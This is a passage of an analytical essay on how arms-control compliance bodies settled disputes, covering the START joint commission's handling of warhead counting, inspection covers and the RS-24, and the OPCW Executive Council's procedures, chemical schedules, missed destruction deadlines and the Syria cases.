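A missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and 100-kilogram re-entry vehicles would count as carrying at least four warheads (0.4 × 1,200 ÷ 100 = 4.8, rounded down), even if its owner had tested it with only two.

The negotiators left the commission to decide whether this formula should apply to a missile whose front section, which holds the warheads, was of a fundamentally new design. Until the commission agreed, the tested number would apply, and neither side could have more than two such types. A deadlock would therefore have left a usable rule in place, whereas the SALT negotiators left none when they failed to define a heavy missile.

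### Inspections, data and five parties

Under START the parties exchanged data on their forces every six months, notified each other of changes, and gave each other recordings of missile telemetry, which they had argued about during the 1980s. The treaty also provided for twelve types of inspection and exhibition, as well as permanent monitoring at certain sites. According to the U.S. State Department's 2005 compliance report, the United States alone hosted 30 inspections a year in 2002 and 2003.

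All this contact produced many small problems. A list published by the U.S. Department of Defense includes agreements on the weight of inspectors' equipment, the use of satellite receivers, the settlement of accounts and the aircraft that could carry inspectors. In the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the United States thanked Russia for its response to a complaint that Russia had flown inspectors in AN-12 aircraft not equipped for passengers.

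The commission also grew to five members after the Soviet Union broke up, when Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START alongside the United States. Because it acted only by agreement, it could easily have deadlocked, particularly if some members stopped attending. Under the revised rules in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the United States and any one of the others could set a date for a session and sign an agreement there. The absent parties then had 30 days to accept the text or object to it. Silence normally counted as consent, though a party that had signed could insist on an explicit answer. Any party could still block an agreement, but it had to give its reasons and, unless the parties resolved the objection first, attend the next session.

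Russia and the United States signed the agreement on ending permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory in October 2009. According to the diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), they signed it alongside talks about a replacement treaty, and the other three governments had to consent afterwards.

### Special sessions

Either side could call an ordinary session. The other had 14 days to reply, and the session had to open within 30 days of the date proposed. For an urgent concern about compliance, a government could demand a special session, which had tighter deadlines:

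- The government receiving the request had seven days to reply. It could accept the proposed date or name another, no more than ten days later.
- Either side could ask for more information about the concern, and the other had seven days to respond. Waiting for the answer did not delay the session.
- The session could last no more than 30 days.

A government that proposed a meeting for 1 March was therefore entitled to one by 11 March, and the session had to finish by about 10 April. The Standing Consultative Commission had no such timetable for compliance complaints.

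The government making the request could also propose a remedy, such as a "visit with special right of access" to the place where it thought the suspicious activity had happened. If the two sides agreed on a visit, they could skip the session. Otherwise, the accused government had to attend and discuss the concern, but it could leave after 30 days without granting any access.

Only the United States could demand a special session about any of the four former Soviet republics, which could demand one only about the United States. Ukraine, for example, could attend a special session about Russia but could not demand one.

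The commission kept its work confidential, but the documents recording its agreements were not confidential unless it decided otherwise. The public can therefore read how the parties settled many of their disputes, but not what they said beforehand.

### Changing the treaty without amending it

Under the commission's protocol, the parties could use the commission to change the protocol itself without going through the treaty's amendment procedure, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". They also used the commission to make similar technical changes to the rules on notifications, inspections, telemetry and the destruction of weapons. When Russia introduced a silo version of a mobile missile, they changed the size criteria for inspections.

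The commission even changed a number in the main text, which it could do because Article IV allowed no more than ten silo and mobile launchers at space launch facilities "unless otherwise agreed". The limits of 1,600 and 6,000 had no such wording, so changing them would have required an amendment. Treaty drafters can therefore decide in advance which numbers a commission may adjust.

The phrase "substantive rights or obligations" is less helpful, because the protocol did not define it and no outsider could rule on its meaning. If all five governments called a change technical, the commission treated it as technical. The only real check was that a national legislature might notice and object.

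The procedure worked well for the Bulava, a Russian submarine missile that travelled in a launch canister. START's rules for missiles in canisters covered only land-based ones. In June 2005 the delegations initialled a joint statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005), which applied the existing counting rule to submarine missiles and extended the definition of "launch canister" to include their canisters. A later agreement covered the exchange of technical data about these missiles. Russia had no reason to resist, because the statement brought its new missile under the ordinary rules without forbidding anything it wanted to do.

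### Warheads under covers

One of the longest-running disputes was about what inspectors could see when they counted warheads. START let them look at the front section of a missile to check that it held no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The inspected side could cover the warheads, presumably to protect their design, as long as the covers did not hamper the count. American inspectors complained that some Russian covers were too big for them to be sure of the count.

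Inspectors saw twelve objects on the SS-18, a heavy missile with ten attributed warheads. Russia said that the two smaller objects were not re-entry vehicles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003) describes the solution. Russian crews would remove the two objects and put them on a stand. Inspectors would check that these were the objects they had seen on the missile, accompany them to a pad about 50 metres from the building, and test them there with radiation detectors.

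A radiation test could not settle the matter by itself, because START counted non-nuclear re-entry vehicles too. Russia therefore also declared that it had no non-nuclear warheads on its SS-18s and did not plan any. The inspectors would answer the question on the inspection form about whether the missile carried too many warheads with an asterisk instead of "yes" or "no", and explain the asterisk in a note.

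The SS-25 carried one warhead, under a cover that the Americans thought might hide more. Russia demonstrated the cover at one of its missile bases in February 2006, and representatives of both countries signed a report of its measurements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out how inspectors could afterwards measure the cover twice, in four places, and compare the averages with the signed figures. The statement allowed a difference of five per cent, which was about 11 centimetres for the demonstrated cover's length of 229 centimetres. Russian escorts would thread a wire through the rear frame so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors would seal the wire. A second sealed cord would stay visible during the 15-minute viewing to show that nobody had swapped the frame.

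If everything matched, the inspectors would record that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads. They had directly confirmed only that the cover was like the one in the demonstration and that the crew had fitted it in the same way. The settlement was therefore only as reliable as the demonstration, which had presumably convinced the Americans that such a cover had no room for a second warhead.

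This was still a much better five per cent rule than the one in SALT II, where the two sides never agreed on the size of the old missile. This time they measured the baseline together before anyone had to apply the rule. They also allowed for a trial by having the statement take effect 30 days after the first inspection under the new procedure, provided that the Americans did not raise unresolved questions about it.

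The United States had to address a similar concern about its Trident II submarine missile. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States demonstrated the missile's cover in Georgia in February 2005. At later inspections, American staff would measure the cover's height above the third-stage motor while inspectors watched. The height had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the version. The inspectors would then add their own asterisk and note that they had "indirectly confirmed" a maximum of eight warheads.

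### Canisters and new launchers

Other settlements left the legal dispute unresolved. Inspectors had the right to measure missile canisters to confirm which type of missile they held, but Russia would not let them measure some canisters on mobile launchers. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXIV* (2002), the United States said that, "as a matter of policy and without prejudice" to its legal position, it would make one measurement a year for each variant of the SS-25 and each new type of mobile missile, and that it understood Russia would permit this.

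Such wording let inspections continue while the United States maintained that it was entitled to more. It was also slow to produce results. According to the State Department's August 2005 report, the parties had still not implemented the arrangement for the SS-27, then Russia's newest mobile missile.

The rules on new mobile launchers left less room for interpretation. START counted a mobile launcher from the moment it first left the factory, and the owner had five days to report the exit. Russia moved some new launchers to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles from the factory without declaring that they had left. It is difficult to argue that launchers at that distance were still at the factory, and the State Department found in 2005 that Russia "continues to violate" the relevant provisions. The practice probably had little military effect, because the launchers still fell under the overall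 limits once Russia declared them.

### The RS-24

Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were reaching the end of their lives in the 2000s, and the only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the SS-27, carried one warhead. Podvig and Woolf explain that Russia wanted to maintain its total number of land-based warheads, and that its only practical option was to put several warheads on each SS-27. In 2007 Russia flight-tested such a missile and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

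The missile's legality depended on that declaration. START prohibited either side from increasing the number of warheads attributed to a missile type, or from flight-testing a missile with more than that number. An SS-27 tested with several warheads would therefore have broken the treaty on its first flight, but a new type could carry up to ten.

The treaty required a new type of missile to differ substantially from existing ones, so that a government could not just rename an old missile. In the SS-25 dispute of the 1980s, the Soviets had said that a missile was old and the Americans had said that it was new. This time the Russians needed their missile, the RS-24, to count as new. Podvig and Woolf consider it essentially identical to the SS-27, and write that its development would normally count as a violation. It was arguably a militarily significant one, since it allowed Russia to deploy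 hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. But the United States never raised it as a compliance concern, apparently because of a political decision not to pursue the matter.

START required launchers and canisters for different types of missile to be distinguishable, but these were nearly the same. It also required the parties to agree in the commission on how to convert a mobile launcher from one type to another. They did so on 5 December 2007, in two sets of statements published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007).

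The first concerned the conversion of a single SS-27 test launcher into an RS-24 test launcher. Russia said the conversion consisted of replacing cables and boxes of launch equipment. It promised to list the launcher separately in the data exchange, declare it to inspectors at the Plesetsk test range, mark it "with paint or in a similar manner", and send the Americans a photograph of the marking. The United States agreed that the launcher counted as an RS-24 test launcher from the time it first left the building where the conversion took place.

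The second concerned canisters leaving the Votkinsk factory, where American monitors watched the gate. A canister for the RS-24 would have a removable front section painted red and a four-digit number painted on its left side. The United States accepted that its monitors could identify these canisters with their existing procedures.

The delegations did not explain in either statement why the RS-24 was a new type. They referred to "the RS-24 ICBM prototype" as though that question had already been settled, and then discussed the paint.

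Podvig and Woolf regard the episode as a success, because strict rules proved flexible enough when both governments wanted to avoid a dispute. There is a good case for this view. The markings let inspectors track the new missile, and its warheads would still have counted towards the treaty's overall limits once Russia deployed it. START had only two years left, and a formal accusation might have damaged the inspections without stopping Russia from building the missile after the treaty expired.

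Critics saw this as an evasion. In October 2009 Senator Jon Kyl, a leading Republican on arms control, said that Russia had "cheated" with its multiple-warhead SS-27, in spirit if not in the letter, according to The Washington Times (2010). The overall limits also offered less protection than they seemed to, because Russia's force was shrinking and the ban on adding warheads was one of the rules that still constrained it. The markings were technical, but they helped both governments overlook a substantive restriction that the Senate had approved.

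On balance this looks more like an agreed evasion than dispute settlement, since the commission never received a dispute to settle. The American decision not to object may still have been sensible, but it was a decision about relations with Russia. The commission's part was to find a way of carrying it out that inspectors could work with. A red-painted section shows an inspector which missile the owner says is in the canister, but the two missiles remain nearly identical.

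### What was still open in 2009

The State Department published no compliance report between 2005 and July 2010, though the law required one every year. The 2010 report found that Russia had kept to START's central limits throughout, but that a number of longstanding compliance issues "remained unresolved" when the treaty expired. It did not identify them. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the replacement treaty for the United States, said that both sides had agreed to keep them confidential, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*. The public record therefore allows only a partial list:

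| Dispute | Who complained | Position when START expired |
|---|---|---|
| Covers on Russian mobile missiles | United States | Resolved, according to Gottemoeller |
| Movement of SS-27 launchers, probably the "break-in" dispute | United States | Resolved, according to Gottemoeller |
| Measuring canisters on launchers | United States | Not public |
| Missing telemetry from some Russian tests | United States | Not public |
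| Five missile silos in California converted for defensive interceptors | Russia | Unresolved, according to Russia |
| Conversion of B-1 bombers to non-nuclear use | Russia | Unresolved, according to Russia |

Gottemoeller described the leftover issues as minor and said they "went away when START went out of force". She also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. This may have been true inside the commission, but the State Department's 2005 report had accused Russia of violations over launchers and telemetry. Gottemoeller was trying to win Senate votes for the new treaty at the time, so she had a reason to present the record favorably.

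Her broader claim is better supported. Ford (2020) wrote *Russian Arms Control Compliance* for the State Department under a different administration. He was scathing about Russian conduct elsewhere, but called strategic nuclear treaties, including START, the one area in which Russia had consistently complied since the Cold War. The violations the department had found concerned inspections and reporting, not the number of weapons.

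In August 2010, Russia published a report saying that the United States had never dealt with a number of Russian complaints (Collina and Crail, 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). Russia objected that the silo conversions at Vandenberg Air Force Base broke the treaty, and that the United States had not shown that the B-1s could not be converted back to carry nuclear weapons. New START, signed in April 2010, prohibited further silo conversions of this kind, and American officials said that Russia's concern was one of the main reasons.

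## The OPCW Executive Council on procedure and definitions, from 1997

The United States and Russia each had a veto in the START commission, so a complaint like the one about the B-1 bombers could stay open until the treaty expired. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gives such questions to an executive council that can decide by vote. The convention prohibits its 193 parties from developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Many parties have chemical industries that handle the same materials a weapons programme would use.

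### Forty-one seats

All the parties sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year and elects the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* divides the seats by region and sets some aside, "as a rule", for the countries with the largest chemical industries:

| Region | Seats | Set aside for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
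| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America, in rotation | 1 | None |

No state has a permanent seat or a veto on the Executive Council. Russia attended the July 2025 session only as an observer, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025).

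The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28, to make a decision of substance. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a decision by abstaining. The Conference also needs two-thirds, but counts only the votes for and against. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, counted 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions in one Conference vote on Syria. The votes in favour were 85 per cent of those that counted, but only 45 per cent of all 193 members, the measure the Council would use. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that wanted the United States to win over the waverers, listed 38 member states as frequent abstainers.

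The third organ is the Technical Secretariat, a staff of inspectors and other specialists under a Director-General. They may not take instructions from any government. They must report to the Council any doubt about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned. The Council can then ask the state to correct the problem by a set date. If that fails, it can recommend measures to the Conference, which alone can suspend a member's rights. In grave and urgent cases, the Council can take the matter directly to the United Nations.

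It is less clear who determines that a state has broken the convention. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that some negotiators expected each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp advised on the negotiations and then spent 13 years at the Secretariat. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power, since letting it decide by majority would make little sense if an accused state could withhold its agreement.

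For about the first 15 years, though, the Council hardly used its majority rule. It tried to settle by consensus more than 60 issues that the treaty's preparatory commission had left unresolved. At first it did so because Russia, Iran and Pakistan had not yet joined and might have stayed out of a body that was already outvoting members. But the Council also delayed or avoided decisions whenever consensus failed, which one observer cited by Trapp called a "culture of deferral". The OPCW's *Executive Council* page still describes consensus as the general practice.

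### Asking for an explanation

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments should first talk to each other if possible. A state that receives a question has ten days to answer it and must explain how its answer resolves the doubt. The question can concern a suspected breach or a related matter "which may be considered ambiguous", a phrase almost identical to one in the 1972 ABM Treaty. The two governments may also agree to arrange inspections between themselves.

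A government can instead ask the Council to get the answer. The steps are then as follows:

1. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, through the Director-General.
2. The accused state has ten days to reply.
3. The Council passes the reply on within another 24 hours.
4. If the requesting government finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may call on the Director-General to form a group of experts, who examine the available data and report the facts.
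5. If it is still dissatisfied, it can demand a special session of the Council, which may recommend whatever it thinks appropriate.

After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the government can also request a special session of the Conference, which requires the support of a third of the members.

In June 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin used this procedure to ask the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan, whose army was fighting a civil war. The Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW's *Note Verbale* (2025) cites assessments by other governments that chemical weapons had been used there. Sudan replied quickly. The Council's covering document for the requests is dated 17 June, and the one for Sudan's answer is dated 23 June. Mauritania's letter is dated 4 June, so the 24-hour rule may not have been followed, though the letter may have been slow to arrive.

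The Council, which included Sudan, discussed the answers in July, noted them and "decided to remain seized of the matter". Some 17 months later the case was still open. Sputnik reports that on 23 November 2026 Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the Conference that the Council was considering it, that the Secretariat had offered Sudan technical help, and that governments with relevant information should share it. The Washington Post had meanwhile reported that Sudan had a secret stock of chlorine weapons. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Conference approved a new list of African members for the Council without Sudan, which loses its seat in May 2027.

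The deadlines produced an answer, but the Council has no deadline for deciding whether that answer is true. Sudan's accusers could also have asked for experts or a special session, and their restraint contributed to the delay as much as the Council's did. Still, *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) had urged governments to use these consultation procedures more often, and the Sudan case at least shows small states using them against a sitting member.

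### The inspection nobody requests

The last step in Article IX is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at any declared or undeclared location in another party's territory, without trying consultation first. The requesting party sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing immediately. The state to be inspected gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival.

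The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both hold seats, the 31 votes have to come from the remaining 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't vote to stop it. This is a strong form of the "red light" rule that UNIDIR described.

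The inspected state can shield equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and Trapp notes that it can delay access for up to 120 hours after it hears of the inspection. That is long enough to move or clean some things, but probably not to move or clean a whole factory. The inspectors report what they found and how far the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether a breach has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

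The negotiators wrote voting rules that make it easy to gather facts about an accused state but much harder to agree on what those facts mean. The state needs the votes of 31 Council members to keep inspectors out, but only 14 members need to vote no or abstain to prevent the Council from finding a breach afterwards.

Trapp wrote in 2019 that nobody had ever invoked a challenge inspection, and there is no sign that anyone has since. The Secretariat still practises for one and reports on its readiness to the Council, as it did in July 2025.

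UNIDIR's explanation, in 2003, was that requesting an inspection amounts to an accusation. Trapp adds that in the Syrian case, governments feared a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself, since no one had tried it before. They preferred missions that the Director-General arranged with Syria's consent. These missions got inspectors into the country, but the parties had never negotiated rules or standards of proof for them, so Syria and Russia could challenge the methods as well as the results.

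A state requesting a challenge inspection must also name the site to be inspected. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the Secretariat to confirm which poison the attackers had used. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued it at the OPCW, according to Trapp. They may not have known which site to name. An accuser must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which could reveal how it obtained that information.

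The most charitable explanation is that quieter methods made inspections unnecessary. Trapp thinks these methods worked reasonably well, if slowly, for late declarations and missing laws. It is hard to say they worked as well for the use of poison gas in war. The longer governments go without using their right to request an inspection, the more hostile the first request will look, which gives each government another reason to leave it to someone else.

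### A ban by purpose

Chlorine is useful for purifying water, but it was also one of the first chemical weapons of the First World War, so a treaty could not sensibly ban it outright or ignore it. Under the convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, and any precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine meets both conditions. An army filling bombs with it fails the first, and a laboratory holding tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient for an experiment that needs grams fails the second.

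Because the rule is about purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can't visit every site that holds toxic chemicals, and they can't determine intent from a sample. The negotiators therefore added three lists, called schedules, with numerical thresholds that determine which plants a state has to declare and which inspectors can visit routinely. Schedule 1 is the strictest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annexure on Chemicals*, the parties decide whether a chemical belongs on it by considering, for example, whether someone has already used it as a weapon or whether its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

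Trapp stresses that a chemical held for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on any schedule. A gap in the schedules therefore weakens verification but does not make any chemical weapon legal, which is a great advantage over a treaty whose only rule is a numerical limit. The drawback is that a state can have a perfect record on its declarations and still be in breach, and proving the breach requires proving what the state intended.

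When a question about the lists comes up, the Director-General can ask the Scientific Advisory Board, which has met since 1998. The Board now has 25 members, who serve as individual experts rather than as delegates and give advice on questions that governments then decide.

Some questions are almost entirely about chemistry. A chemist can replace the hydrogen in a nerve agent with a heavier form of hydrogen, and the result is just as deadly but is not strictly the molecule named in the schedule. The Director-General asked about such variants in 2016, and the board recommended treating them as covered by the original chemical's entry. A 2013 request concerned riot control agents such as tear gas, which states must declare if they hold them for that purpose. The board reviewed 59 chemicals to advise which ones qualified, according to the OPCW.

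### How dilute is dilute enough

The question of when states must declare mixtures took far longer to settle. Industrial chemicals are rarely pure, and the convention requires states to declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical if the chemical is easy enough to recover, and present in a large enough quantity, to pose a risk. The negotiators left the numerical thresholds to be decided later.

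Concentration limits were still missing when the convention took effect, so governments wrote their own rules, and identical plants could be declarable in one country and not in another. The Conference recognised this in the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999) and confirmed that both the amount of a chemical and its concentration would matter, but it set no limit. In the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000), it exempted from declaration mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of the milder chemicals, those in Schedule 3 and Part B of Schedule 2.

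Part A of Schedule 2 was harder to settle. It lists only three entries, all toxic in their own right: the pesticide amiton and its close relatives; BZ, a drug that causes delirium; and PFIB, a poisonous gas that forms as a by-product when factories make non-stick plastics. The Conference asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study the limits and hoped to decide in 2001. The board reported on time, in February 2001, but the Conference did not decide until December 2009.

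What took the other eight years was evidently not the science. The Conference's decisions repeatedly refer to the economic and administrative effects on member states, and a low limit means paperwork and inspectors for companies that had neither before. A review conference in 2008 "noted with concern" that the issue was still open and told the Council to get on with it. The text of the eventual decision, the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009), records no vote, and the Council was still working by consensus at the time. For PFIB, the rule combines with the convention's own thresholds like this:

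| Share of PFIB in the mixture | When the plant must declare |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent or less | Never |
| Above 1 and up to 10 per cent | If it handles a tonne or more of PFIB a year |
| Above 10 per cent | If it handles more than 100 kilograms of PFIB a year |

A plant that handles 100 tonnes of a 2 per cent PFIB mixture has two tonnes of PFIB and must declare it, while a plant that handles 5,000 tonnes of a 1 per cent mixture has 50 tonnes and does not have to. The convention's original test was based on both ease of recovery and total weight, but the 1 per cent line leaves out weight. That trade-off is fair if very dilute mixtures are too troublesome to exploit, but inspectors can no longer argue about it plant by plant.

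Each state then had to put the limits into its own law "as soon as practicable". The United States brought its regulations further into line only in 2023, when a rule in the Federal Register lowered its concentration threshold. In July 2025 the Secretariat was sending governments the OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) to ask whether they had adopted the 2009 limits and, if not, what difficulties they faced.

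### Novichok agents

The parties moved much faster on the Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In 2013 none of them was on a schedule. A former Soviet scientist had published details of them, but the Scientific Advisory Board said that year that it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. The use of a Novichok in the Salisbury attack ended that uncertainty.

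In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia proposed its own list at the end of November. The convention has a shortcut under which such a change, if recommended by the Council, is approved without a vote unless a party objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus in January 2019 and took up the Russian list in February. Russia objected to the Western proposal, which sent the matter to the Conference.

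The Conference adopted the Western proposal and a revised version of the Russian one on 27 November 2019, both by consensus. The new entries took effect in June 2020 and were the first changes to the schedules. The process took 13 months from proposal to adoption, compared with 12 years for dilute mixtures. Trapp, writing while the process was under way, calls the organisation's record of updating its schedules slow, which seems fair given that they had not changed for over 20 years.

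Russia's consent is understandable. Listing a chemical does not accuse any state of anything, and Russia got its own entries added in return. The general purpose criterion also already banned the agents as weapons. Listing them added a requirement that states declare any they held and open the facilities that made them to inspection.

### Drugs in the air

In October 2002, Chechen gunmen took about 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl, which act on the central nervous system, and then stormed the building. Well over a hundred hostages died, most from the drugs.

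This was not obviously a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the permitted uses of toxic chemicals. It defines riot control agents narrowly, as unscheduled chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects soon wear off, but it does not specify whether the police may use anything stronger. The general purpose criterion could not settle the dispute, which was about the scope of a permitted purpose.

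The scientific difficulty is controlling the dose. An anaesthetist can watch one patient and adjust the drug, but people in a gas-filled hall inhale very different amounts, and an amount that only sedates one person can stop another from breathing. By 2018 the Scientific Advisory Board considered the technical discussion exhausted and the remaining questions a matter of policy.

Australia, Switzerland, the United States and others had been pressing for a ruling on the use of aerosolised drugs that act on the central nervous system. On 1 December 2021, 19 years after the Moscow theatre siege, the Conference of the States Parties adopted one by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia voted against it. Under the ruling, using these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

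Opponents argued that the majority was rewriting the convention. They had a point about the procedure, because a formal amendment fails if one party votes against it, and ten voted against this text. Trapp reports the same complaint about an earlier majority decision on Syria. Supporters replied that the Conference was interpreting words already in the treaty, which is part of its job, and that nothing in the decision bans a chemical or affects tear gas.

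The Standing Consultative Commission's 1978 statement on radars served a similar purpose, but both governments had to accept it first. The Conference could give its interpretation without the consent of the government whose conduct had raised the question. Russia may not consider itself bound by that interpretation, however, and no one at the OPCW can make it say that it is.

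## The OPCW Executive Council on missed deadlines and Syria, 2006–2026

The OPCW's largest compliance cases were about missed deadlines and chemical weapons use, and had little to do with definitions. The United States warned years ahead that it would miss the final deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, and Russia was even further behind. The Executive Council let both countries continue destroying their weapons under closer supervision, without finding a violation. Syria claimed to have given up its weapons, but investigators concluded that it was still using them. The Council accused Syria by majority vote, and the Conference of the States Parties then suspended Syria's voting rights.

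### The deadline of April 2012

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its original members until 29 April 2007, ten years after it took effect, to destroy their stockpiles. The Conference could extend a state's deadline by up to five years. In December 2006 it gave South Korea until the end of 2008 and India until April 2009, and both finished early. Russia and the United States got the full five years, until 29 April 2012.

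Albania acknowledged in 2003 that it held 16 tons of chemical weapons. It never asked for an extension of its 2007 deadline for destroying them. Two days before the deadline, it told the Council that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished that July, so it was technically in violation for less than three months.

The American and Russian delays were much larger. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of the roughly 28,000 tons it had declared, and Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its roughly 40,000 tons. Libya, which had about 1,400 tons, stopped work in February 2011 when a heating unit failed, and UN sanctions and a civil war then delayed repairs. The convention allowed no extension beyond 2012. Uzumcu (2024), who was Director-General at the time, recalled "lengthy and sometimes fierce debates" about what to do.

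Amending the convention would have been risky, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Article XII, on sanctions, did not fit either. It lets the Conference suspend the rights of a state that has failed to carry out a request from the Council in time, and the Council had made no such request. On 1 December 2011 the Conference instead adopted an arrangement for the three late states, apparently under its general power to decide any question within the convention's scope:

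- Each state had to submit a plan for destroying what remained, with a completion date.
- It had to report its progress regularly to the Council and receive visits at its destruction sites.
- It went on paying for both the destruction and the inspectors' verification.
- The Conference did not declare any of the three in violation.

*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) describes this as an informal non-compliance procedure, like those in environmental treaties. Such procedures are meant to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing, and they can start before it has broken any rule. In the 1990s, for example, Russia warned that it would miss its obligations under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the other parties set conditions some weeks before its deadline. The OPCW's Conference similarly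 acted five months before the destruction deadline. The article's author, who took part in the convention's final negotiations, recalled no discussion of such a procedure and thought the negotiators may have expected extensions to be enough.

The comparison explains the arrangement well, but the legal basis was a very broad general power, which the Conference had also used in 2002 to dismiss a Director-General, José Bustani. An international tribunal set the dismissal aside because Bustani had not had a fair hearing, but it did not find that the Conference had exceeded its powers.

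Iran objected that the American position was "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". It wanted the Conference to recognise the breach, report it to the United Nations and set a short time limit. On a literal reading of the convention, Iran was probably right. The United States could have argued that the convention also requires states to give the highest priority to safety during destruction. It did not explicitly make this argument, which would not have covered Russia or Libya.

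Russia planned to finish destroying its declared stockpile in December 2015 but finished in September 2017. Libya planned to finish in December 2016. The United States planned to finish in September 2023 and finished that July, two months early but more than eleven years after the deadline. In *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council* that October, Britain's representative, Roper, acknowledged that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

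Tolerating the missed deadlines made sense because the late states admitted the delay and inspectors could measure how many tons remained to be destroyed. A formal finding of violation would not have made the destruction plants work faster.

### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention in September. The Executive Council ordered their destruction on 27 September, 17 days before the convention took effect for Syria, and the UN Security Council backed the order the same day.

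Syria declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all of them. The chemicals it declared for removal left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. But the Technical Secretariat doubted that Syria had declared everything, and from 2014 its Declaration Assessment Team asked Syria to explain gaps and contradictions in the declaration. By May 2026 the Secretariat had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

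### The mandate to name an attacker

Meanwhile the attacks continued. An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission established whether someone had used toxic chemicals, but it could not say who. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. The mandate lapsed in November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

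Governments that wanted the work to continue took the matter to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. Sixty-five, a third of the membership, requested a special session of the Conference. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Fernando Arias, who became Director-General that July, created the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

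Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, and that letting the OPCW do so required an amendment to the convention. The argument has some merit, because the convention does not mention a team for assigning responsibility. But Russia had accepted a broad reading of the Conference's powers in 2011, when it needed more time to destroy its own stockpile.

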